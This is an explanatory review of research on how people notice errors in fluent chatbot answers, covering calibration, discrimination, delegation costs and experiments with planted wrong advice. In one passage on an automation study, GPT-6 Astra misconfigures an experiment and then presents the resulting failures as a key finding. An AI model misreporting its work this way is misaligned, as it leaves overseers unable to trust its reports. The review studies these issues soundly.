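# Noticing errors in fluent AI answers, and what checking them costs

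## What makes a fluent error hard to see, and what checking means

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer questions in clear, assured prose even when the answer is wrong. A fluent error is a wrong statement in such prose, with no outward sign of the mistake. Fluent errors are a particular problem for non-experts, who often ask a model because they don't know the subject and so can't judge the answer from their own knowledge. They can check it against something else, but that takes time, and they usually asked the model in order to save time.

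Suppose a man wants to borrow $12,000 over four years at 6% a year, and asks a chatbot for the monthly payment. The chatbot explains how instalments work, correctly notes that the interest part shrinks as he repays the loan, and gives the payment as $261.82. The right figure is $281.82. Nothing sets the wrong number apart from the correct sentences around it, and the man has never worked out a loan payment, so he has no sense that $262 is low. If he budgets on that figure, he will be $960 short over the four years.

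### Why good prose is weak evidence

Someone who writes easily and precisely about loan repayments has probably dealt with a few. Fluency is much weaker evidence of knowledge in a language model, which learns from a vast body of text which words tend to follow which. The model learns grammar and tone from nearly every document, but a particular fact may appear in only a handful or in none, so it can write faultless prose about something it doesn't know. Researchers call output a hallucination when it is plausible but false, or when it lacks support in the source it should rest on. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out that hallucinations appear in the same fluent and often confident language as everything else, and that users can come to mistake polish for reliability. Hedges such as "I'm not sure, but" could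 show readers where an answer is less reliable if models put them in the right places.

The chat format may itself make false claims seem more credible. Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero (2026), in *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums*, showed 405 people four short health texts, two true and two false. Some people saw them as online articles, some as ChatGPT conversations and some as forum posts, and all rated each text's credibility from 1 to 5. The false texts averaged 2.17 as articles and 2.56 as chatbot conversations, while the true ones scored about the same in both formats (3.17 and 3.09). The gap between true and false was only about half as wide in the chatbot version. The false texts scored even higher as forum posts, at 2.83, so the effect is not specific to AI. Four claims are also too few to support a general rule. The researchers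 kept length and content as alike as they could, so the study tests presentation more than fluency.

They asked every reader how credible each text was. A man working out his budget isn't asked that, and being asked may make a large difference. In *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, Levine (2021) sets out truth-default theory, which holds that people passively accept what others tell them until something triggers doubt. Levine's favourite example comes from psychology laboratories, where research assistants often pose as fellow participants and the real participants almost never suspect it. Their accuracy is near zero, compared with about 54% when experimenters ask people to sort truths from lies.

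That theory concerns human liars, so applying it to chatbots is an analogy, though a reasonable one. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) draw on the same research when reviewing how people handle wrong answers from chatbots. They say users are trying to finish a task and seldom stop to ask whether a statement is true. Ibrahim and colleagues add that people short of time or attention may skip the check. If this is right, researchers who ask "is this answer correct?" are prompting participants to question it, so those participants probably catch more errors than they would in ordinary use.

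### Suspecting, verifying, relying

Blanchard and colleagues distinguish three things that studies often treat as one. Suspicion (they write "skepticism") is recognising that an answer may be wrong or may need checking. Verification is comparing the answer with another source, and they separate attempting this from succeeding at it. Reliance is whether the answer affects what the person decides.

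The man with the loan can combine these in almost any way. He may suspect the payment is too low, have no time to look into it, and sign anyway. He may distrust chatbots on principle and reject the answer without looking anything up, as he would have rejected a correct one. He may have no doubt about the figure but still type the loan into a bank's online calculator, because he does that with every figure. He may try to check and fail because he finds a bank's example of the same loan over five years, sees a payment of $232, and concludes that $262 over four years sounds about right. He may check successfully and see $281.82 on the calculator, but assume he mistyped and keep the chatbot's number. Or he may use the figure without doubting or checking it.

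Real users also seem to check answers without being suspicious of them. Pyae (2026), in *Verification Without Distrust*, surveyed 153 frequent chatbot users, and 67% agreed that they double-check chatbot information before acting on it. If distrust drove the checking, those who trusted chatbots most should have checked least, but there was almost no correlation between trust and checking (0.01). This is weak evidence, since most respondents were students, the survey measured each attitude with a single question, and people may overstate how much they check. Still, it counts against reading every check as a sign of doubt.

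The distinction matters because researchers mostly measure the last step, reliance. Of the 18 studies listed in the table in Blanchard and colleagues' review, all examine reliance, six examine verification, and two examine suspicion. When a participant follows a wrong answer, the result is overreliance, which Ibrahim and colleagues stress is a behaviour and not a feeling. That result doesn't show whether the participant noticed nothing, had doubts and dismissed them, or checked badly, and those problems need different remedies. Blanchard and colleagues cite one experiment in which a warning about AI as a source made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not significantly reduce the influence of the specific false claims they then read.

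### Catches and false alarms

The detection rate is the share of wrong answers that a person marks as wrong or refuses to follow. A person who rejects every answer has a detection rate of 100%, so the rate has to be read together with the false alarm rate, which is the share of correct answers that the person marks as wrong or refuses to follow.

In the lie-detection research that Levine describes, suspicious people catch more lies but also misjudge more truths, and the gains and losses average out. People may also lean towards doubt once someone asks them to judge. Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero cite a meta-analysis of more than 190,000 participants in which people rejected true information more often than they accepted false information.

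How useful a person's doubts are depends on a further number, the base rate: the share of all the answers in front of them that are wrong. Write $p$ for the base rate, $d$ for the detection rate and $f$ for the false alarm rate. Among the answers that the person flags, the share that really are wrong is

$$\frac{p\,d}{p\,d + (1-p)\,f}$$

Suppose a reader catches 60% of wrong answers and wrongly flags 20% of right ones. If 50 answers in 100 are wrong, the reader flags 30 of those and 10 right ones, so three flags in four are correct. If only 5 in 100 are wrong, the same reader flags 3 wrong answers and 19 right ones, so about one flag in seven is correct. In an experiment, the researchers set the share of wrong answers by deciding how many to plant. In ordinary use, that share is the model's error rate on that kind of task. As models improve, readers spend a larger part of the effort of following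 up doubts on answers that were right.

### Calibration and discrimination

People and models can also express degrees of confidence, which can be judged separately on calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely confidence matches the share of answers that are right, so 70% of the answers someone is 70% sure about should be correct. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its average level.

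In the toy table below, three readers state how sure they are that each of ten answers is right. Seven of the ten are.

| Answer | Truth | Ana | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 70% | 95% | 90% |
| 2 | right | 70% | 95% | 90% |
| 3 | right | 70% | 95% | 60% |
| 4 | wrong | 70% | 85% | 60% |
| 5 | right | 70% | 95% | 90% |
| 6 | wrong | 70% | 85% | 90% |
| 7 | right | 70% | 95% | 90% |
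| 8 | right | 70% | 95% | 60% |
| 9 | wrong | 70% | 85% | 60% |
| 10 | right | 70% | 95% | 90% |

Ana is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone find the errors. Ben is far too sure of the wrong answers, but anyone who checks the three answers he is least confident in will find all three mistakes. Cleo is somewhere in between.

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, sort the answers into groups by stated confidence, take the gap in each group between average confidence and the share that is right, and average the gaps, giving bigger groups more weight:

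$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\bigr|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$, $N$ is the total number of answers, $\text{acc}_b$ is the share of the group that is correct, and $\text{conf}_b$ is the group's average confidence. Ana has one group, with no gap between accuracy and confidence, so her ECE is 0, a perfect score. Ben's seven answers at 95% are all correct (a gap of 0.05) and his three at 85% are all wrong (a gap of 0.85), so his ECE is 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.85 = 0.29. Cleo's is 0.08.

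For discrimination the common measure is the AUC, short for "area under the curve". It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUC} = P(c_{\text{right}} > c_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(c_{\text{right}} = c_{\text{wrong}})$$

An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect sorting. Ana gets 0.5 and Ben gets 1. Cleo's answers form 21 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has more confidence in 10 pairs and ties in 9. Each tie counts as half, so Cleo's AUC is 14.5/21, or about 0.69.

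Someone with limited time to check usually benefits more from good discrimination than from good calibration, because they can use it to decide where to look. Good calibration lets them estimate how many errors to expect, which helps them decide whether to check at all. A model's stated confidence can fail on both counts. *Correction or Manipulation?* (2026) tested how AI agents respond to users who push back. The agents' stated confidence was mostly between 83 and 99, even on incorrect answers, and the researchers could not use it to sort the questions.

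### What handing over a task costs

These quantities feed into a simple sum. Handing a task to a model takes time to write the instructions, time to wait (if the person can do nothing else meanwhile), time to check the result, and time to repair what the check turns up. Errors that survive the check cost something later, when somebody acts on them. Delegation pays if all of this comes to less than the time it would take to do the task oneself:

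$$t_{\text{instruct}} + t_{\text{wait}} + t_{\text{check}} + p\,d\,R + p\,(1-d)\,L < t_{\text{self}}$$

Now $p$ is the chance that the model's output contains an error, and $d$ is the chance that the check finds it. $R$ is the time to repair an error, and $L$ is the later loss from an error the check misses, measured in the same units of time as $R$.

Say a task takes an hour by hand. Instructing the model takes 5 minutes, waiting 2 and checking 15; a repair takes 20. If one output in five contains an error and the check finds half of them, repairs average 2 minutes per task, and the total is 24 minutes before any later damage. One task in ten still goes out with an error in it. The 36 minutes saved on each task cover that damage only if an escaped error costs less than six hours on average. Cut the error rate to 2%, keep everything else the same, and the limit rises to 63 hours. (Keeping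 everything else the same is generous, since people may check less carefully once errors become rare.)

The sum leaves out the time spent on false alarms. It also leaves out the errors in a person's own work, so a strict comparison would be between the errors missed in the model's work and those missed in the person's. Someone who could not do the task at all has to compare using the model with paying a person who can, and may be unable to do the 15-minute check without a source or tool to compare the answer against. How long to spend on the check is a separate problem with its own formal model.

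In late 2026, $p$ depends heavily on the task. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested models on simple questions chosen because earlier models had got them wrong. The top five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but on average they got all 16 tries right, across four versions of a question, only 85.8% of the time. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a test of harder factual recall, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 answered 79% of questions correctly and about 12% wrongly, and declined to answer or gave partial answers on the rest. On Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*, which tests legal work, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra met 93.8% of the grading criteria but passed only 15.0% of tasks outright.

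Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, writes that the newest models' weak spots are harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors or hallucinations. They may also be harder to check. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave leading models real tasks from their own research group and graded the output as they would an employee's. The best models met 65% of the requirements, and a human still had to evaluate and fix each mistake. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return any answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

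## How sure people are of model answers compared with the model itself

Before a language model writes each word, it computes a probability for every word that could come next. Those probabilities are a rough guide to whether its answer is right, but chatbot users usually see only the finished text. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much of this information reaches readers by comparing the confidence of 301 people in the United States in a model's answers with the model's own confidence. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in January 2025.

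### How the researchers measured confidence

OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM2 answered four-option exam questions from MMLU, a large collection that runs from high-school to professional level. The researchers took the probability that the model gave to each of the letters A, B, C and D, then rescaled the four to add up to 1. If a model puts 40% on C, 25% on A, 10% on B, 5% on D and the rest on other words, the letters add up to 80%, so its confidence in C is 0.40/0.80, or 50%.

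GPT-4o-mini answered trivia questions, typically in a word or two. The questions had no answer options to compare, so the researchers showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the relative probability of "true" as its confidence.

The researchers then told the model which answer it had given and asked it to explain that answer. Participants read 40 questions with these explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was right, without seeing the model's own estimate. They also answered the multiple-choice questions themselves.

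The models were highly confident about most questions in the full sets, so a random sample would have contained few low-confidence answers. The researchers instead drew roughly equal numbers of questions from four bands of model confidence, although GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 had too few answers in the lowest band to fill it. This gave a good spread of confidence levels but made the questions harder than usual, which affects how to interpret the results.

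### The calibration gap and the discrimination gap

The calibration gap is the difference between how closely people's confidence matches the model's accuracy and how closely the model's own confidence does. The discrimination gap is the difference in how well the two kinds of confidence separate right answers from wrong ones. The table gives both measures for the 122 people who read ordinary explanations. A lower ECE means better calibration, and a higher AUC means better discrimination.

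| Model | ECE, model | ECE, people | AUC, model | AUC, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM2 | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.781 | 0.593 |

Given one right answer and one wrong one, people's confidence was higher for the right one about 59 or 60 times in 100, and the models' confidence was higher for it 75 to 78 times. This difference, the discrimination gap, is similar for all three models.

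The calibration gap is less consistent. It is large for the two models that answered exam questions, mainly because people overrated them, and it almost disappears for GPT-4o-mini, which answered trivia questions. On trivia, the model was somewhat underconfident, while people were off by a similar amount but were more often overconfident. UC Irvine (2025), the lead author's university, said when announcing the study that people generally overestimate the accuracy of model output. The exam results support that claim better than the trivia results do.

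Steyvers and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences may be part of why so little of the model's doubt shows in its explanations. They also suspect that once a model has committed to an answer, it writes whatever fits that answer. Their prompt would encourage this, since it gave the model an answer and asked for a justification. Consistent with this second explanation, *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) later found that models were more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own than when it appeared as the user's. For some wrong answers, confidence was close to zero when the answer was attributed to the user and as high as 60% when it was attributed to the model.

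There was no real evidence that people who rated themselves as knowledgeable about a topic were better at spotting GPT-3.5's errors. Their AUC was 0.600, against 0.579 for everyone else.

### Longer explanations

In a second experiment, with 179 people, the researchers varied how sure the model's explanations sounded (sure, somewhat sure or not sure) and how long they were (long, short, or no reasons at all, as in "I am sure that the answer is [A]"). Depending on the model, the median length was 64 to 115 words for the long versions and 24 to 34 for the short ones. It was 9 words for the versions without reasons.

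People were most confident in the long explanations, less confident in the short ones, and least confident in the bare statements. The model's answer was already fixed, so the extra words could not have made it more accurate. They also didn't help people judge the answer, though they could have, for example by exposing a bad step. The average AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare statements, and the evidence leaned towards no difference.

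Those figures are even lower than in the first experiment, probably because the researchers assigned the wording regardless of how confident the model was, so a correct answer was as likely to come with "I am not sure" as a wrong one. The instruction to sound unsure could also change the reasoning. On a physics question about two carts that collide and stick together, GPT-3.5 correctly answered that they have the same velocity afterward. When told to explain why it was not sure, it wrote that the carts might not be moving in the same direction. Its short version of the same explanation ended by naming a different option as correct.

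The length effect could also arise outside the laboratory. In the loan example, the chatbot correctly explains how instalments work, which makes the whole answer look more competent but doesn't show that the monthly payment is right.

### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

Steyvers and colleagues then asked what would happen if a model said "I am not sure" only when its confidence was low, and "I am sure" only when it was high. To find out, they went back to the ratings from the second experiment, kept those where the wording happened to match the model's confidence, and discarded the rest. For GPT-3.5, they kept "not sure" explanations when confidence was up to 65%, "somewhat sure" ones from 65% to 75%, and "sure" ones above 75%.

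People's AUC in the remaining ratings was 0.694 for GPT-3.5, 0.652 for PaLM2 and 0.689 for GPT-4o-mini. This closed about two-thirds of the discrimination gap for GPT-3.5, a third for PaLM2 and half for GPT-4o-mini. Calibration also improved for all three.

These numbers somewhat overstate the improvement, because the researchers chose the cut-offs that worked best on the same ratings they then reported. But the improvement doesn't depend entirely on that choice. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, the AUC for GPT-3.5 was still 0.649, compared with 0.589 for ordinary explanations. An additional experiment with 81 people and a different way of rewording the explanations gave similar results. How people would respond to a model that always matched its wording to its confidence is still untested, and they might learn to rely more on its hedges.

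Matching the wording to the model's confidence helped people tell which answers were doubtful, but it did not raise their accuracy, because they didn't know enough to replace those answers with better ones. On the multiple-choice questions, people went with the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose something else, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those same questions.

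The method also depends on the model's confidence being informative. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) tested hedges with people in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*. The hedges helped when the researchers placed them on answers known to be wrong, but did not reliably help when the model's own uncertainty determined which answers were hedged.

### What the hard questions do to the result

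Sampling questions evenly across confidence levels lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 85% on the full set of questions to 63% on the sample. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 63% to 55%, and PaLM2's from 51% to 50%.

The model's accuracy on the chosen questions affects calibration much more than discrimination. A reader who is 80% sure of every answer would have an ECE of 0.25 on the GPT-3.5 questions in the experiment, close to the real participants' 0.264. On the full MMLU set, the same reader's ECE would be 0.17. It would be zero with a model that is right 80% of the time, and with a still better model the reader would be underconfident. The reader's AUC would be 0.5 in every case.

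Models have already passed that point on MMLU. In *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026), GPT-5.4 got 157 of 1,500 MMLU questions wrong, or about 10%. People may also have become more confident in models. But the finding that people overrate model answers depends on how often those models were wrong, so it can't be carried over to a model that is right about 90% of the time.

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models said they were 88% confident on average but were right 79% of the time, and that they were more overconfident on harder questions. Psychologists have long known the same pattern in people. An experiment that uses hard questions will therefore tend to find more overconfidence than ordinary use would, at least when confidence is compared with the accuracy of the answers.

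The discrimination gap is more robust, because AUC compares right answers with wrong ones and doesn't depend on how many there are of each. But AUC does depend on which answers are in the sample. GPT-4o-mini's own AUC was 0.85 on a broad sample of 5,000 trivia questions and 0.78 on the harder selection. People might also do better on an ordinary mix of questions, since they would know some of the easy answers themselves, but Steyvers and colleagues didn't test this.

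### What newer models change

Newer models are more accurate, but their confidence is not consistently a better guide to which answers are wrong. In *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, GPT-5.4's AUC was 0.82 in applied subjects but only 0.54 in formal ones, barely above chance. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviewed published results on factual questions and found that most AUCs fall between 0.70 and 0.85, so the models in the Steyvers study were fairly typical. Calibration doesn't reliably improve with each release either. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) compared the stated confidence of 15 models on 200 questions and found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated.

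*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) is the closest retest of how sure people are of model answers. High-school graduates judged answers to difficult maths, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The answers came from DeepSeek R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Half were wrong, and participants earned a bonus of 25 cents for each one they judged correctly. Those who saw only the answer accepted 60% of the right answers and 54% of the wrong ones.

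With yes-or-no judgements and equal numbers of right and wrong answers, AUC equals the share of judgements that are correct. Here it is 0.54, a little below what Steyvers and colleagues found. The paper concludes that the model's written reasoning persuades people without informing them, but its figures suggest some benefit. People who saw the full reasoning accepted 75% of the right answers and 54% of the wrong ones, for an AUC of 0.60. They recognised more of the correct answers but were no better at rejecting errors. Each condition had only 25 people and about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so differences of a few points mean little.

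These detection rates look even worse when errors are rare. People who saw only the answer rejected 46% of the wrong answers and 40% of the right ones. If they rejected answers at those rates when only 10% were wrong, as with GPT-5.4 on MMLU, about 11% of the answers they rejected would be wrong, so checking those answers would find hardly more errors than checking the same number at random.

Knowing the answer to the particular question does help. When people who saw no explanation said they knew the solution immediately, 80% of their judgements were correct, compared with 47% when they said they couldn't solve the problem. This is consistent with the finding that self-rated expertise made no difference with GPT-3.5, because someone who knows a fair amount of physics may still not know the answer to a particular physics question.

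Poelitz and colleagues found no discrimination at all in a different kind of task. Their 210 participants read exchanges in which a person described a puzzle piece and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 picked one and reported that it had placed it. People who saw only the model's ordinary messages, which were vague, accepted 78% of the wrong choices and 79% of the right ones. On average, they rated a choice 78% likely to be right, but only 36% of the choices were. On these turns, the model's own confidence was no better than chance at separating right choices from wrong ones (AUC 0.5), so there was no discrimination gap between people and the model.

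DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4.1 both came out in the first half of 2025, so even these retests used older models than people use now. Still, there is no obvious reason why the remaining errors of better models would be easier to recognise from the text.

### When people can check

Steyvers and colleagues told participants not to look anything up for the trivia questions, and Palod and colleagues chose problems that their participants were unlikely to be able to solve. This isolates what people can tell from the text, but it leaves out verification. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,000 American AI users in *When Should I Trust This?* and found that most verify answers at least some of the time, mainly by looking elsewhere or inspecting sources. An AUC of 0.59 therefore doesn't show how well people do with a search engine and time to use it. It also doesn't show how well they do when nobody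 asks them to judge the answer, which may well be worse.

In the puzzle study, when Poelitz and colleagues let people see the board as well as the model's messages, acceptance of wrong choices fell from 78% to 30%. Acceptance of right choices also fell, from 79% to 65%. Most answers take more work to check than a puzzle piece, though.

In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) put 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a popular programming forum, to the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. They found incorrect information in 52% of the answers. Few of the mistakes were easy to spot. Only 2% of the faults in the code were syntax errors, which a computer typically reports at once, while 48% were logic errors.

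The researchers then asked 12 programmers, 11 of them students, to judge ChatGPT's answers to some of these questions alongside answers written by people. The programmers could search the web and run the code, but could not look at the forum or ask ChatGPT. They overlooked 39% of the wrong answers, even though they identified which answers were ChatGPT's about 81% of the time. When asked why they had missed errors, seven mentioned the logical explanations and the complete, readable solutions, and six mentioned their own lack of expertise. However, as with GPT-3.5's exam answers, self-reported familiarity with the topic was not significantly related to catching errors.

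The 52% error rate belongs to a model several generations old. The 39% is rough because it comes from 12 programmers who each got through about five questions. Kabir and colleagues also don't report how many correct answers the programmers wrongly rejected. The time limit probably matters more. Everyone used the full 20 minutes, which gave them about two minutes to read, test and rate each answer. They would presumably have caught more errors with more time, but someone who turns to a chatbot for a quick answer may not spend even two minutes checking it.

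## Experiments with deliberately wrong answers: reasoning puzzles and medical advice

Asking people to judge a chatbot's answers can put them on guard. Researchers can instead give people a task of their own, offer them a chatbot, and secretly make some of its advice wrong. The researchers then know which advice is wrong and can watch what people do with it.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used deliberately wrong AI answers in three experiments with 1,372 people and 9,593 trials, a trial being one person answering one question. They preregistered all three, recording their hypotheses and analysis plans beforehand. Participants solved seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which a wrong answer comes to mind at once and the right one takes some thought. In a similar puzzle, a notebook and a pen cost $2.20 together, the notebook costs $2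 more than the pen, and the solver has to find the price of the pen. Many people think of 20 cents, but then the notebook alone would cost $2.20. The right answer is 10 cents.

Each question came with a chat window running OpenAI's GPT-4o, which participants could use freely or ignore. Hidden instructions made it randomly give the right answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation.

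### How often people followed wrong advice

In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could use the chatbot. The second group opened the chat on a little over half of the questions. When they did, they followed correct advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time.

The second figure makes the chatbot look more harmful than it was, because its wrong advice was always the tempting answer, which many people would have given anyway. People working alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. People with the chatbot got 71.0% right when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. The 14-point drop from 45.8% to 31.5% is an average over all the questions, including those where the participant never opened the chat. If an unopened chat had no effect, the whole drop came from the 53% of questions where people opened it, and on those it was about 27 points.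 So for every 80 times that people followed wrong advice, they would probably have got only about 27 of the puzzles right without it.

Across all three experiments, people who opened the chat accepted wrong advice 73.2% of the time. They rejected it and answered correctly 19.7% of the time, and rejected it but gave another wrong answer 7.1% of the time, for a total rejection rate of 26.8%. The first experiment's 20.2% also counts all rejections, so it should be compared with the 26.8%, not the 19.7%.

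The pooled rate is higher partly because of the third experiment. In it, 238 of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after every question whether they had been right. This group rejected wrong advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for people who got neither payment nor feedback.

Having the chatbot also made people more confident. In the first experiment, their average confidence was 77.0%, against 65.3% for people working alone. Some of that increase was justified, since they got about 51% of the puzzles right overall, compared with 46% for those working alone. But people who happened to receive more wrong advice were not significantly less confident. In the third experiment, Shaw and Nave asked for confidence after every answer and found that it did not differ significantly between questions with right and wrong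 advice.

Shaw and Nave call this behaviour "cognitive surrender", by which they mean adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, where someone hands over part of a task, as with a calculator, but keeps thinking about it. In the data, they count every accepted wrong answer as surrender and every successful correction as offloading. This measure is rough, because someone who read the chatbot's explanation carefully and found it convincing also counts as surrendering.

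### Telling wrong advice from right

Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, separates a general willingness to reject advice from sensitivity, the ability to tell wrong advice from right. It assumes that every answer leaves the person with some amount of doubt, that wrong answers leave more of it on average, and that the person rejects an answer when the doubt passes a threshold. Sensitivity, written $d'$, is the distance between the average doubt about wrong answers and the average doubt about right ones, in standard deviations:

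$$d' = z(\text{share of wrong answers rejected}) - z(\text{share of right answers rejected})$$

The function $z$ turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve. In the first experiment, people rejected 20.2% of wrong answers and 7.3% of right ones, so $d'$ is −0.83 − (−1.45), or about 0.6. A $d'$ of 0 would mean that they could not tell right answers from wrong ones. With a $d'$ of 0.6 and equal numbers of right and wrong answers, someone using the best possible threshold would sort about 62% of them correctly. The participants sorted about 56% correctly, because they rejected so few answers.

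The same calculation for all the conditions gives this:

| Experiment and condition | Wrong advice rejected | Right advice rejected | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.2% | 7.3% | 0.62 |
| 2, no time limit | 25.4% | 19.7% | 0.19 |
| 2, 30 seconds per question | 27.7% | 32.6% | −0.14 |
| 3, no payment or feedback | 20.0% | 12.4% | 0.31 |
| 3, payment and feedback | 42.3% | 7.8% | 1.22 |

When people received payment and feedback, they rejected twice as much wrong advice and less of the right advice, so greater suspicion alone does not explain the change. With 30 seconds per question, people rejected right advice slightly more often than wrong advice, although some of these rejections may just mean that people ran out of time. The three conditions with no payment, feedback or time limit range from 0.19 to 0.62, so the 0.6 figure does not hold for chatbot users in general.

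If the chatbot were wrong only 5% of the time and people rejected its advice at the rates in the first experiment, then out of 1,000 answers they would reject 10 of the 50 wrong ones and 69 of the 950 right ones. They would miss 40 errors, and only about one in eight of their rejections would be correct, compared with one in twenty if they rejected answers at random. At the rates of the group with payment and feedback, between a fifth and a quarter of rejections would be correct.

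People can also reject a wrong answer without finding the mistake in it. Some may have already solved the puzzle and dismiss the chatbot's answer without reading the explanation, while others may act on a hunch. In the pooled data, more than a quarter of the people who rejected wrong advice gave a different wrong answer. Under the time limit, there were about twice as many failed corrections as successful ones.

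### Is it a mistake to follow a chatbot that is usually right?

Someone who gets fewer than half of these puzzles right alone would score higher by copying a chatbot that nearly always gets them right. Even in the first experiment, where the chatbot was wrong about half the time, people who had it scored a little higher than people who didn't. Shaw and Nave write that surrender is "not inherently irrational" and that deferring to a statistically better system may even be the best policy. But they worry that people may not know when or why they have deferred.

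In their third experiment, participants who received payment and feedback got 64.2% right on the one question without a chatbot and 63.3% on the questions with one. This weakens the case for deferring, because under these conditions a chatbot that was wrong half the time no longer helped people on average.

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, used AI advice that was nearly always wrong. In five experiments, 3,132 people answered questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. When nothing was at stake, people without the advice got 27.5% right and people with it got 9.2% right. In the experiment that measured confidence, average confidence was 29.6 out of 100 without the advice and 75.9 with it. People with access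 to the advice rarely said "I don't know". In the first experiment, they declined 6% of the questions, compared with 36% for people without it.

The participants had no way of knowing that the tool was unreliable, which weakens Marcoccia and colleagues' argument that its unreliability rules out calling this sensible delegation. It was reasonable to expect a chatbot to know the answers. When the researchers tried three leading models on the same questions, all three failed on the hardest one but were often right on the others.

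The participants' response to payment also fits this explanation. Some of them gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. Under those rules, a person can expect to gain money by answering whenever they think they are more likely to be right than wrong. Participants with AI advice and money at stake had an average confidence of 73.5, so most of them were right to answer, given what they believed. The drop in correct answers is harder to justify, because some participants must have accepted the chatbot's wrong answer in place of a right one that they knew or would have guessed.

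Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss five science, logic and probability questions with an AI assistant. Depending on the group, the assistant started out always right, right half the time or always wrong. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, an assistant with a record of wrong advice persuaded them 21% of the time, compared with 67% for one with a record of right advice. Without that feedback, the assistant with the wrong record persuaded them 48% of the time and the one with the right record 38%. So people lost trust quickly when they could see the errors, but they learned almost nothing from the conversations alone about which assistant was reliable.

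When Marcoccia and colleagues varied only payment, it raised the share of correct answers among people with AI advice by only 5 to 7 percentage points. Feedback may therefore explain more of the improvement in Shaw and Nave's third experiment than payment does. In ordinary use, feedback often comes late or never. A man who budgets on the wrong loan payment finds out when the bank takes the first instalment, and someone who repeats a false date from a chatbot may never find out.

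### Wrong medical advice

Most people can't work out a diagnosis as they can the price of a pen, but they know something about common symptoms. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) showed 115 people, mostly in Germany, the United Kingdom and Switzerland, 15 short chatbot replies about chest pain, rashes, headaches, heartburn and a child's fever. Five were inaccurate. Participants said whether they agreed that each reply was accurate.

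On average, 58% of participants disagreed that the inaccurate replies were accurate (range 42% to 77%), 19% were neutral and 23% agreed. For the accurate replies, an average of 14% disagreed (range 3.5% to 30%). These disagreement rates give a $d'$ of about 1.3. The participants recognised far more wrong advice than Shaw and Nave's participants rejected.

Denecke and Gabarron decided which replies were accurate, using standard medical knowledge, and no clinician checked their labels. Everyone saw the replies in the same order, so people may have become more critical as they went along. The study also asked about imaginary situations, and someone with real chest pain might be more careful, or more eager to believe that it is nothing.

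In *MEDHALU*, Agarwal, Jin and colleagues (2026) compared laypeople with experts on the same answers. They asked GPT-3.5 to write plausible but wrong answers to real health questions and mixed these with correct ones, so that about three quarters of the answers were wrong. Thirty people with a degree in health or medicine and thirty without one then judged 500 of them. The paper's main measure is macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives equal weight to recognising wrong answers and right ones. Experts scored 0.70, laypeople 0.57 and GPT-4 0.56.

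On the largest of the three question sets, the published accuracy figures imply that laypeople caught roughly 60% of the wrong answers and experts nearly 80%, while both groups wrongly flagged about one in ten right answers. The experts said they used their own knowledge and also looked answers up on medical websites, so their lead came partly from checking. On the set with the longest and most personal questions, even the experts judged only 59% of answers correctly.

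Some of the "wrong" answers were unhelpful but not false. When asked what hydrogen peroxide drops would do to a broken eardrum, the model wrote that they "can damage you", which a reader could reasonably accept. The comparison with GPT-4, released in 2023, is also out of date.

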